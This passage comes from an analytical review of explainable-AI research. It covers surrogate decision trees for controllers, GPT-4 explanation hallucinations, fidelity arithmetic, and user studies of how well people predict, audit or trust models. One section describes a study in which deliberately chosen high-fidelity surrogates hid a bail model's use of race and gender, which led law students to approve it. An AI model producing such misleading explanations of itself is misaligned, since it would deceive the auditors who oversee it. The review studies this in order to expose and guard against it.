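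Almost everyone would rather read the explanation than the 32 conditions. But the explanation leaves out nearly all of them, including a second room with rubble, and adds a motive that isn't in the tree. That motive is a reasonable guess and the most useful part of the explanation, because it suggests what the engineer will do next. The language model has to make this kind of guess for every explanation.

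### A second place to lose fidelity

A written explanation can mislead people in a way that a tree alone cannot, because the text may misdescribe the tree. For a tree alone, reading accuracy *r* and fidelity *f* guaranteed a prediction accuracy of at least *r* + *f* − 1. If the text conveys the tree's rule correctly in a share *w* of cases, and *r* now refers to reading the text, the minimum becomes

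*r* + *w* + *f* − 2.

In the earlier example, where the minimum was 70%, one wrong text in ten would lower it to 60%.

The first loss, between controller and tree, is easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues report that the trees matched 83% to 100% of the controllers' actions in the rescue mission, 78% in *Pac-Man* and 75% in a small navigation task. To avoid explaining the wrong action, the system writes an explanation only when the tree and the controller agree. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the user without an explanation in up to a quarter of states, possibly including those an auditor most wants to ask about. Agreement on an action also doesn't show that the tree's rules reflect how the controller chose it.

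The prompt obscures this last problem by describing the conditions on the path to the language model as the features that the agent "chooses to look at", when they are the features that the tree tests. In an example conversation from the first 2023 paper, a user asks why the medic ignored a victim in a nearby room. The language model replies that the victim may not have been part of the medic's decision, and that this could be a flaw in its algorithm. The path can't support that conclusion, because the controller may have taken the victim into account even though the tree did not test for it.

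The second loss comes from the wording. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations for hallucinations, meaning false facts or faulty reasoning. When GPT-4 received the path, the hallucination rate ranged from 0% to 15%, depending on the strategy and situation. When it received no information about the controller's behaviour, the rate was 12% to 60%. Giving it samples of the controller's past actions instead of a path sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it nothing, apparently because its answers became less cautious.

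An explanation can be free of hallucinations and still be wrong about what the controller is doing. The controllers in this test followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the right answers. The table shows how often explanations based on the path were correct, with 20 explanations per row.

| Strategy and situation | Correct strategy | Correct destination or target |
|---|---|---|
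| Rescue first, target several moves away | 70% | 75% |
| Rescue first, target one move away | 100% | 100% |
| Explore first, target several moves away | 90% | 25% |
| Explore first, target one move away | 100% | 70% |

When the pair was exploring and the target was some way off, 15 of the 20 explanations got the specific target wrong, because a path lists conditions but not destinations and GPT-4 had to guess. Zhang and colleagues write that the path gave the most accurate explanations in every category except distant targets under the rescue strategy. But their table shows another exception, nearby targets under the exploring strategy, where explanations based on past actions named the right target 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the path.

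The path helped most when the controller behaved unexpectedly. In some states, a rescuer and an explorer would make the same next move but different moves later. When the controller was exploring in these states, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time with the path and never without it. Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that any agent on a rescue mission would rescue people as soon as possible. Human participants often assumed the same, which makes such errors particularly hard to catch because readers already expect the false explanation.

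These rates apply to GPT-4 as it was in 2023, and the 2025 paper reprints the accuracy figures without a new test. A more recent language model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but its statements about motives and destinations would still be guesses based on a path through an imperfect tree.

### What people did with the explanations

Zhang and colleagues compared the explanations with a plain list of the path's conditions, explanations that GPT-4 wrote from samples of past actions, and explanations by a human expert.

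| | September 2023 | November 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 40 | 29 |
| Preferred to the plain list? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred to explanations from past actions? | Not tested | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did people prefer the expert's? | No | No | Yes |
| Did people predict the next move? | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 results suggested that people liked the explanations as much as an expert's. The 2025 study, which used a five-point scale, did not repeat that finding. Two small studies in 2023 also let people ask the language model follow-up questions. In the larger one, ten people found asking questions helpful when the controller was exploring, but largely unnecessary when it behaved as they expected.

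The 2025 study is the only one of the three that measured understanding by asking for predictions. Participants, mostly university students, watched the agents move, predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, the plain list, or explanations from past actions.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. Both report that the odds of a correct prediction were about 4, 14 and 18 times as high in the three comparisons, but they assign these figures to different comparisons. For the comparison with no explanation, the figure is 4 in the main text and 14 in the appendix. Someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time would be right 73% of the time under the first figure and 90% under the second. The appendix is probably correct,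 since the comparison with no explanation had the most data and the figure of 14 has the smallest standard error.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their explanations work as well as an expert's, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 16 pairs of answers differed between the two kinds of explanation, and the reported p-value implies that they split ten to six. The split would have had to be at least 13 to three to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

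Here too, participants' preferences did not match how useful the explanations were. They predicted much worse with explanations based on past actions than with those based on the path, but liked both about equally. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations, but did not predict measurably better with them.

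People predicted the next move less well with the plain list than with GPT-4's looser version, even though the list reproduces the tree's path word for word. This suggests that more fidelity is not always better. For this task, a short summary that is sometimes wrong seems to be more useful than an exact list that is too long to absorb. Zhang and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an explanation needs to be only faithful enough to be useful, much as a rough idea of what a pet wants is enough to live with it. An auditor can tolerate less inaccuracy, because the conditions a summary leaves out may include the fault.

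It is unclear whether readers can spot the errors. In the second 2023 study, about half of the explanations from past actions contained a hallucination, but this did not significantly affect which explanation people chose. In the 2025 study, participants marked the statements they thought were false. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between these marks and the real errors, and they conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. But the margin of error runs from odds about a quarter as high to odds ten times as high, so the result is too imprecise to show whether people can find the errors.

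### A faithfulness check for scheduling programs

A computer could check some of the wording before anyone reads it. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, suggest such a check for programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. Their programs are directly interpretable policies, so the wording is the only place where fidelity can be lost. At each step, a program picks one of several standard scheduling rules. One of them begins by choosing the job with the most work remaining if

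1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0.

The five quantities lie between 0 and 1. For example, AO is the share of operations that are available, and ST measures how much the remaining operations differ in length. Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain this program in words. They propose that an explanation should pass only if it mentions no quantities absent from the program and gives the right direction of influence, positive or negative, for each quantity. They don't report running this check.

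This check would catch an explanation that invented a quantity or got a sign wrong, but an explanation with correct signs can still lead to a wrong prediction. Hu and colleagues explain the condition by saying that the program picks the job with the most work remaining when AO is high and ST is low, which would pass the check. But if AO is only 0.1, ST is 0.3 and the other three quantities are 0.5, the sum is 0.12, and the program still picks that job. A factory planner who relied on the explanation would expect a different rule. A stricter check could generate many states, compare the explanation's prediction with the program's choice in each, and count how often they match.

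A similar check on the search-and-rescue explanations could flag any room they mention that is not on the tree's path. It would miss an explanation that named the wrong destination if that room was on the path.

Hu and colleagues call experiments with people a valuable step for future work. There is no evidence yet on whether planners would predict the schedule better from the program, ChatGPT's description of it, or both.

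## Experiments that vary fidelity and measure understanding

A more faithful surrogate is usually larger, and people may make more mistakes when they read it. Enlarging a decision tree can therefore improve or worsen their predictions of the controller. Researchers have run experiments that vary how closely an explanation matches a model, but the models were classifiers and a music recommender, not controllers.

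### How fidelity and reading accuracy combine

Suppose a controller has only two actions, braking and not braking. As before, *f* is the surrogate's fidelity and *r* is a person's reading accuracy. The person can predict the controller correctly in two ways: by reading the surrogate correctly when it matches the controller, or by misreading it when it doesn't, so that the two mistakes cancel out. If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

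prediction accuracy = *fr* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*).

The table applies this to two invented surrogates.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Reading accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tree | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59 |
| Small tree | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 |

The small tree is much less faithful, but people who use it predict the controller better. The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

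prediction accuracy − 0.5 = 2(*f* − 0.5)(*r* − 0.5).

A coin toss would be right half the time, so each bracket measures an advantage over guessing. Because the brackets are multiplied, a weakness in one limits the benefit of the other. For example, someone who reads a tree no better than chance learns nothing from it, even if its fidelity is perfect.

For the large tree to be as useful as the small one, people would have to read it correctly about 77% of the time. Slack and colleagues' participants read decision trees with two possible outputs correctly at that same rate. At that rate, raising fidelity from 95% to 100% would add less than three percentage points to prediction accuracy. Eliminating reading errors while keeping fidelity at 95% would add about 21.

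In practice, people's mistakes and the surrogate's are probably not independent. People may make more mistakes in complicated states, which a simple surrogate is also more likely to get wrong. With two actions, more of the mistakes would then cancel out, and people would predict better than the formula implies. The same happens when a driver overrules the tree because its output looks dangerous. If people instead read the tree most carefully in the emergencies it gets wrong, fewer mistakes cancel out.

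We can allow for any such pattern by writing *q* for the share of cases in which both mistakes occur. Prediction accuracy is the minimum given earlier, *r* + *f* − 1, plus 2*q*. For the large tree, *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.05, so prediction accuracy lies between 55% and 65%. For the small tree, *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.10, so it lies between 70% and 90%. The small tree is therefore better in this example even if the independence assumption is badly wrong.

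With more than two actions, a person who misreads an incorrect tree will rarely guess the controller's action by luck, so prediction accuracy is close to *fr*. If fidelity is below 50% in some group of states, as in the invented emergencies described earlier, the first bracket is negative, and careful readers would predict a two-action controller's choices in those states less accurately than careless readers would.

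### Trees of one, two and three levels

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, studied how people's performance and opinions change as a surrogate tree gets deeper. The researchers worked at Cardiff University and Airbus, which funded the study. They recruited 57 psychology undergraduates with no experience in AI or computer science.

The students learned that an AI had been trained to identify the region a wine came from and that its performance was nearly perfect. Their job was to do the same task as well as the AI. For each wine they saw seven measurements, including alcohol, hue and magnesium, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and chose between two regions. One group had no tree. The other groups had a tree of depth one, two or three. The experiment had three phases of 60 wines each:

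1. *Training*: after each answer, participants found out whether it was correct.
2. *Test*: they received no feedback, but those with a tree could still see it.
3. *Test without the tree*: only the three tree groups took part.

Participants also rated their understanding and trust on a scale of 1 to 9, up to three times during the session. The table shows how the groups differed, and its last column gives the share of the variation between people that their group accounts for.

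| Measure | Result | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Much higher with a tree than without, and very similar at all three depths | 59% |
| Decision time | About three times as long at depth three as at depth one | 66% |
| Rated understanding | Rose with depth | 37% |
| Trust in the tree | Clearly highest at depth three | 28% |
| Trust in the AI | Rose with depth | 17% |

The deeper trees took longer to use and made people feel they understood the AI better, but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Zhang, Hall and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a ceiling effect, meaning scores were already too high to leave room for improvement. After a pilot, they had made the task easier by dropping a third type of wine and six of the original 13 measurements. They note that many tasks had the same problem in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research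 agency, which included 11 user studies with about 12,700 participants.

This experiment uses tree depth as a proxy for fidelity, but Zhang, Hall and colleagues do not report the fidelity of the three trees or describe the AI. Similar prediction accuracy at all depths therefore has at least two possible explanations. A single question may already have sorted most of the wines correctly, so that the trees hardly differed in fidelity. Alternatively, the deeper trees may have been more faithful but harder to read. For example, people would reach about 90% accuracy with either a depth-one tree of 90% fidelity that they read perfectly or a depth-three tree of 98% fidelity that they read correctly 92% of the time. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring the existing answers against each tree's output.

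Even with that information, depth and fidelity would still vary together, so nobody can tell from the ratings whether people trusted the depth-three tree because it matched the AI more closely or because it looked more thorough. Zhang, Hall and colleagues suggest that people who had worked hard to follow a deep tree may also have wanted to believe the effort was worthwhile.

The questions behind the understanding score also make it likely to rise with tree depth. The score averages seven ratings, and judging by the list of questions, only two are about how well participants understand or can predict the AI. The other five are about whether the tree is helpful, satisfactory, accurate, complete and detailed. A tree with three levels is more detailed than a tree with one, so participants who rate it as more detailed are only describing it correctly. The seven ratings were highly correlated,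 which suggests that participants based them all on a general opinion of the tree.

Calling the AI nearly perfect creates another problem, because predicting the answer of an AI that is almost always right is practically the same task as finding the right answer. Someone could learn to sort wines from the feedback and score well without knowing how the AI does it. The two tasks differ when a controller makes a mistake, which is when a passenger or an auditor most needs to predict what it will do.

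The last phase tested whether people had learned anything they could use without the tree. Their accuracy dropped significantly, but Zhang, Hall and colleagues conclude that having seen the trees still helped. The comparison is uneven, because the group without a tree did not take this last test and had seen 120 wines in total, against 180 for the others. People may also have memorised the rule, which is easy when the tree has one question. A memorised rule would still be useful to an operator who can't consult a diagram during an alarm.

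Students who saw no tree generally trusted the AI more than those who saw a tree of depth one or two. Zhang, Hall and colleagues suggest that a very simple explanation can reduce trust, but they report no statistical test of this difference, and each group had only about 14 people. Still, it would make sense for students to doubt that an AI was nearly perfect after seeing a diagram that reduced it to one question.

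### The truth and the whole truth

A surrogate can be unfaithful by describing something wrongly or by leaving it out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) treats these as separate failures. An explanation is *sound* if everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* if it covers the whole system. A fidelity score does not distinguish between the two, so a decision tree for driving that omits a rare manoeuvre could have the same action agreement as one that gives a wrong rule for a common manoeuvre.

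The experiment used a working music recommender. Each participant named five artists. The system found listeners with similar taste among about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm, then picked 20 more artists from what those listeners played. It chose songs by these artists by combining the votes of 100 decision trees that used features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a computer-science background listened to up to eight recommended songs each. They had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

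Kulesza and colleagues lowered soundness by using surrogates. Some participants saw a sample of the real 100 trees. Others saw a single tree trained to imitate those trees, or a simpler surrogate with only one question.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Overview of the whole system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the real trees | Yes | 4 |
| Medium | Medium | One surrogate tree | No | 5 |
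| High | Low | Sample of the real trees | No | 4 |
| Low | High | One-question surrogate | Yes | 4 |

The more complete versions also listed more of the similar listeners, and all but the least complete version showed how certain the system was about each song. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

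They expected the medium version to do best and the fullest version to overwhelm people. Instead, people with the fullest version took three of the top four places, and most of those with the medium version were near the bottom. With four or five people per group, this result is suggestive at best. If the versions made no difference, some group would still take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time.

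Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with the two most complete versions mentioned more of the features that the system used (5.5 each, against 4.3) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). Soundness was a drawback when the overview was missing, and people who saw the real trees without it had some of the worst scores. Participants in the two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3). They kept going back to the song explanations, and those who also had the overview looked at it less than people with the one-question surrogate did.

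Kulesza and colleagues marked answers against the real recommender, whereas Qian and Zhao counted an answer as correct if it matched the surrogate. If someone given the single surrogate tree said that the system followed one path through one tree, Kulesza and colleagues marked the answer wrong, even though it accurately described the explanation on paper. This is the right rule for testing whether people understand the system, but it means that a low score could come from misreading the explanation or from correctly reading an unsound one. This may be one reason why only people with the fullest version correctly described how the system chose songs.

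Some participants noticed that the one-question surrogate was too simple. Loudness appeared in its explanations so often that one participant complained, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". The three lowest trust scores came from people who were given this surrogate, while most people with the fullest version trusted their explanations. Here trust increased with soundness, as a designer would want. However, participants' ratings barely distinguished inaccurate explanations from incomplete ones. Their accuracy and completeness ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, and people with the low-soundness, high-completeness version also rated it as incomplete.

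All 17 participants also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. Readers of a decision tree for driving might similarly assume that the car can detect a pedestrian's face.

In both this experiment and the wine study, participants had little trust in the most simplified explanation. But Kulesza and colleagues asked about trust in the explanation, and people can distrust a surrogate while trusting the system it explains. Their less sound surrogates were also smaller. The researchers ranked soundness as high, medium or low, but did not report how often each surrogate agreed with the recommender.

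### Changing fidelity without changing size

To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers need explanations that differ in fidelity but not in length. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran such an experiment with software that flags offensive tweets. Every explanation highlighted four words, which were the ones that most influenced the classifier in the faithful version and random ones in the unfaithful version.

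To check the difference, the researchers gave each classifier only the four words and counted how often it gave the same answer as for the whole tweet. The answers matched 97% to 100% of the time with the faithful words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

The experiment used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The third had learned from reversed labels. Each of the 286 participants with valid data saw one classifier with faithful highlights, random highlights or none. They labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's answers. Finally, they rated their understanding and trust on five-point scales.

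| Classifier accuracy | Rating | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Understanding | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 97% | Trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | Understanding | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 76% | Trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | Understanding | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3% | Trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Fidelity affected people's ratings only for the medium-accuracy classifier, where random highlights significantly reduced trust. Faithful highlights never raised trust above the no-explanation level, and both faithful and random highlights lowered it for the best classifier. By contrast, *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) cites earlier work as showing that even inaccurate explanations increase trust. The effect evidently depends on the kind of explanation, since a well-written but false reason may look convincing in a way that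 randomly highlighted words in a tweet do not.

Participants' behaviour differed from what they said. Papenmeier and colleagues looked at cases in which people had labelled a tweet correctly and the classifier then gave the wrong answer. With the 97% classifier, people switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time if they saw faithful highlights, 17% if they saw random ones, and 6% if they saw none. Faithful highlights may therefore have made people more willing to follow a rare mistake. The classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, which leaves roughly 30 cases per group. The gap between 36% and 6% was significant, but the gap between 36% and 17% could be due to chance. The researchers describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

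The classifier that was nearly always wrong shows why ratings of understanding should be interpreted carefully. It always gave the opposite answer to the 97% accurate classifier, so participants could predict it just as easily by expecting the wrong answer. Yet they rated its predictability at about 2 out of 5, compared with about 3 for the accurate classifier. They seem to have rated whether the classifier agreed with them rather than whether they could predict its answers. The participants in the wine study, who believed the AI was nearly perfect, may have done the same.

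Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust and perceived understanding but not actual understanding, because they did not ask participants to predict a classifier's answer. They also showed participants highlighted words rather than a surrogate model that a person can follow to an output.

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies the fidelity of a controller's surrogate while holding its size fixed. In the closest studies of controllers, Qian and colleagues and Qian and Zhao graded participants' answers against the surrogates, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues explained only states in which the tree and the controller agreed. These experiments therefore could not show what happens when a tree is wrong.

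A researcher could easily make suitable surrogates by changing the action on one or two leaves of a finished tree, which lowers its fidelity without adding a question or altering the layout. Another way is to fit trees of the same depth to larger and smaller ranges of states, as Poyiadzi and colleagues did with classifiers. If reading accuracy stayed at 90%, then by the formula, raising fidelity from 80% to 95% would raise prediction accuracy for a two-action controller from 74% to 86%. A much smaller improvement would suggest that people were relying on something other than the tree.

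### High fidelity and misplaced trust

The formula is about predicting actions. An auditor has to decide whether a system should be in use at all, and may decide wrongly even with a surrogate that matches the system perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with a very small example. A model has two inputs, one permitted and one forbidden, which are equal in all the available data. The model outputs 1 whenever the forbidden input is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 whenever the permitted input is at least zero. Their outputs always agree on this data, but the surrogate does not show that the model uses the forbidden input.

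Inputs do not have to be identical for this to happen. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a respectable-looking surrogate with high fidelity exists whenever a model could do nearly the same job without the forbidden inputs. The result uses three quantities:

- *d* is how often the best possible surrogate, with no restriction on its inputs, disagrees with the model.
- *a* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that looks acceptable, meaning that it uses the inputs people want and avoids the forbidden ones.
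- *b* is the extra disagreement that results from requiring a surrogate of that substitute to look acceptable too.

Some acceptable-looking surrogate then disagrees with the original model in at most *d* + 2*a* + *b* of cases. If *d* is 2%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.5% (invented figures), the surrogate's fidelity is at least 95.5%. The substitute's term, *a*, is counted twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back.

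They then tested whether such surrogates mislead people, using decisions about bail. In the United States, a judge may release a defendant before trial if the person is unlikely to flee or commit another crime. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 features each. They recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom said they knew the bail process in depth; the rest had at least some familiarity with it. The students first said which features a model should and should not use. They most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

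Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built a model that these students would reject. Its if-then rules used race and gender but ignored the two features the students most wanted it to use, and its accuracy was 83%. The researchers then fitted three surrogates to the model and showed each of 41 students either one surrogate or the model's actual rules. The students had to say whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

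| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates differ in fidelity by less than two percentage points, but approval of the same model ranges from 9.1% to 88%. Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is still much too large to be chance. The students' written reasons show that they mainly looked for race and gender. All of them had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not prevent the error.

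A developer could not have relied on a minimum fidelity score to catch the problem. The surrogate with 98.2% fidelity led most readers to approve a model they would otherwise have rejected, and any minimum at or below that score would have accepted it. A minimum of 98.5% would have rejected it and accepted the honest surrogate, but only because the honest one happened to score slightly higher. The students correctly saw that the rules they were shown did not mention race, and drew a reasonable but false conclusion about the model.

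The misleading surrogates came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that high fidelity does not prevent deception, but not how often ordinary distillation misleads people by accident. Such accidents may be especially likely with controllers, because a controller's own behaviour creates correlations. For example, if a driving network always slows down behind lorries, low speed and a lorry ahead will usually occur together in its recorded driving.

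Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six students who had not taken part in the main test question the model by asking for different surrogates, including one that described its behaviour separately for each race or gender. Only one of the six was willing to trust the model. That is close to the result for people who saw the real rules, but six people are too few for a reliable estimate. The students also already knew that race and gender were the features to ask about, whereas a clinician who reads a dosing tree may not know which input to suspect.

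Another safeguard is to test the model's inputs directly. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* used decision trees as surrogates for game-playing agents and scrambled the features that mattered most in the trees. The agents' behaviour changed significantly, which is evidence that they relied on those features too. The same test would have exposed the bail surrogate that 88% of readers accepted, because scrambling previous jail time would not have changed the model's decisions. It might not have exposed the surrogate that 70% accepted, since the model may have used all the features in it. To detect that this surrogate omitted race, someone would have had to scramble the inputs it left out.

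## Experiments on auditing, correcting and working with a controller

A person predicting a controller's next action starts from a known state and follows one path through the tree. An auditor is checking whether the controller behaves badly in any state it could reach, so there is no given state to start from.

Suppose the four-leaf highway tree described at the start is applied to a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with a broken-down car standing 31 metres ahead in the same lane. The gap is not below 30 metres and the speed is not below 30 metres per second, so the tree's output is "do nothing". The next decision comes one second later, when the gap is one metre. Anyone given this state can follow the tree to "do nothing", but to find the fault, an auditor has to think of the state unprompted, notice that the tree doesn't check the speed of the car ahead, and judge whether a car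 could ever stand still on this road.

Approving a controller therefore means accepting a claim about every state:

for every reachable state s, the action π(s) is acceptable.

Proving that a controller behaves acceptably in every state requires checking all of them, while a single bad state is enough to disprove it. Verification software can sometimes check every state, but only after someone has defined "acceptable" precisely.

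### Do these rules guarantee a win?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a task with this structure. Participants read *formal specifications*, logical formulas that limit what a robot may do, rather than a surrogate. The robot's planning software can choose any path that satisfies the formula.

The specifications used signal temporal logic, or STL, which attaches time windows to conditions on measured quantities. Two of its operators are:

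- G[a, b] φ: condition φ holds at every moment from time a to time b ("always").
- F[a, b] φ: condition φ holds at some moment from time a to time b ("eventually").

A hypothetical specification for a robot on a grid is F[0, 30](x = 8) ∧ G[0, 30](y < 5), which requires the robot to reach column 8 at some point in the first 30 steps and stay below row 5 throughout. If an opponent stands in row 3, the formula permits many safe paths but also one straight into the opponent. The specification is therefore unsafe, even though a reader can easily picture the robot obeying it and winning.

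The experiment used a game of capture the flag. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

- Valid: every path that obeys the specification wins.
- Invalid, because no path can obey it.
- Invalid, because some path that obeys it loses.

Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case showed either the raw formula, an indented English translation, or a decision tree. The participants were volunteers from the general public and researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. All participants earned extra money for correct answers.

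On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 15 correct.

Most errors were failures to notice that a specification allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake in an audit. People judged specifications valid much more often than invalid, both when they were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning path.

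The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and they disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest. As in the highway study by Tambwekar and Gombolay, people were not more accurate with the format they preferred. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with longer and more deeply nested specifications, but the effect was not significant.

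Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation in ranks. But they were very confident in both their correct and incorrect answers. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for correct answers, so a manager could not use a checker's confidence to decide which approvals to recheck.

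Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues in which people decided whether one given path satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, as expected if checking one path is easier than checking all of them. But they had also studied or worked with temporal logic and chose between two answers instead of three, which may explain part of the gap.

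### Making people produce examples

If people approve a specification after imagining one good path, making them look for more paths might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 55 people, most of them new to formal methods. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red robot. A robot that can stay put or step in four directions has 5³⁰ (about 10²¹) possible sequences of 30 moves, so nobody could try them all.

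Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The operators appeared as words such as "always" and "eventually", and the study did not include a decision-tree format. One group answered without having to draw anything. The other two had to draw paths before answering. An answer of "valid" required three permitted paths that won, and "invalid" required one permitted path that lost. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

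| Group | People analysed | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths, with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out eight people who gave up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud session. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time but did not significantly improve accuracy. The printed test statistic does not match its p-value, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither version is close to significant. The groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published averages and spreads, drawing paths with feedback could have made accuracy anywhere from about 6 percentage points worse to 16 points better.

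In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn permitted paths than people who correctly rejected it. So some wrong answers came from people who understood the rules well enough to draw three winning paths, but then treated three examples as proof. Some right answers rested on a losing path that the specification did not allow, which does not show that the specification is invalid.

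One participant searched for bad cases more effectively by imagining that the robot was "trying to get tagged" and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for edge cases, or recruiting people who already do this for work, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

The overall accuracy of 65% does not show an improvement on the 45% from 2023, because the 2024 study had two possible answers instead of three, used different specifications, and excluded people who gave up. The bias towards "valid" did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Participants in both studies had low accuracy and poorly calibrated confidence.

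*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for teaching a computer a specification without having to read a formula. A person labels single paths and answers questions in ordinary language. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

### From specifications to surrogates

A specification is harder to audit than a surrogate in some respects and easier in others. One difficulty is that a specification lets the robot choose among many paths. A policy tree with one action per leaf determines what the robot does in each state, so its auditor has fewer possibilities to consider, although traffic and chance still produce many different runs.

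The decision trees in the 2023 experiment also served a different purpose from policy trees. They tested conditions on the robot's path over time, not the current state, so they did not show which action comes next. The trees did no better than formulas, but this is weak evidence about how well people would audit a policy tree.

In one respect, the participants' task was easier than reading a surrogate. The robot had to obey the specification, so a correct verdict about the formula was also correct about the robot. But a correct verdict about a surrogate can be wrong about the controller, as the faulty *Pong* tree showed.

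The 45% and 65% figures therefore do not predict how well people would audit a driving tree, but people would probably reason about it in a similar way. Someone who reads the highway tree, pictures the car overtaking smoothly and approves it has made the same mistake as the participants who stopped at a winning path.

### Transparent models and overlooked mistakes

Operators often have a narrower task than auditors. They see one case and the model's output for it, and must notice if the output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing inside a model helps people notice such errors. The experiments used price prediction rather than control, and the 3,800 participants were laypeople recruited online.

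Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw its formula and others saw a black box. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. In the two-fact version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000.

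In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly best at guessing the model's output, so the formula was a success by the standard of most experiments on readable controllers.

But the same people did not make better use of the predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. The more important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicts a price $700,000 higher for three bathrooms than for one, even if buyers wouldn't want the extra two. People who could see the model's formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

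| Experiment | People | Change in design | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message points out the odd layout | No clear difference |

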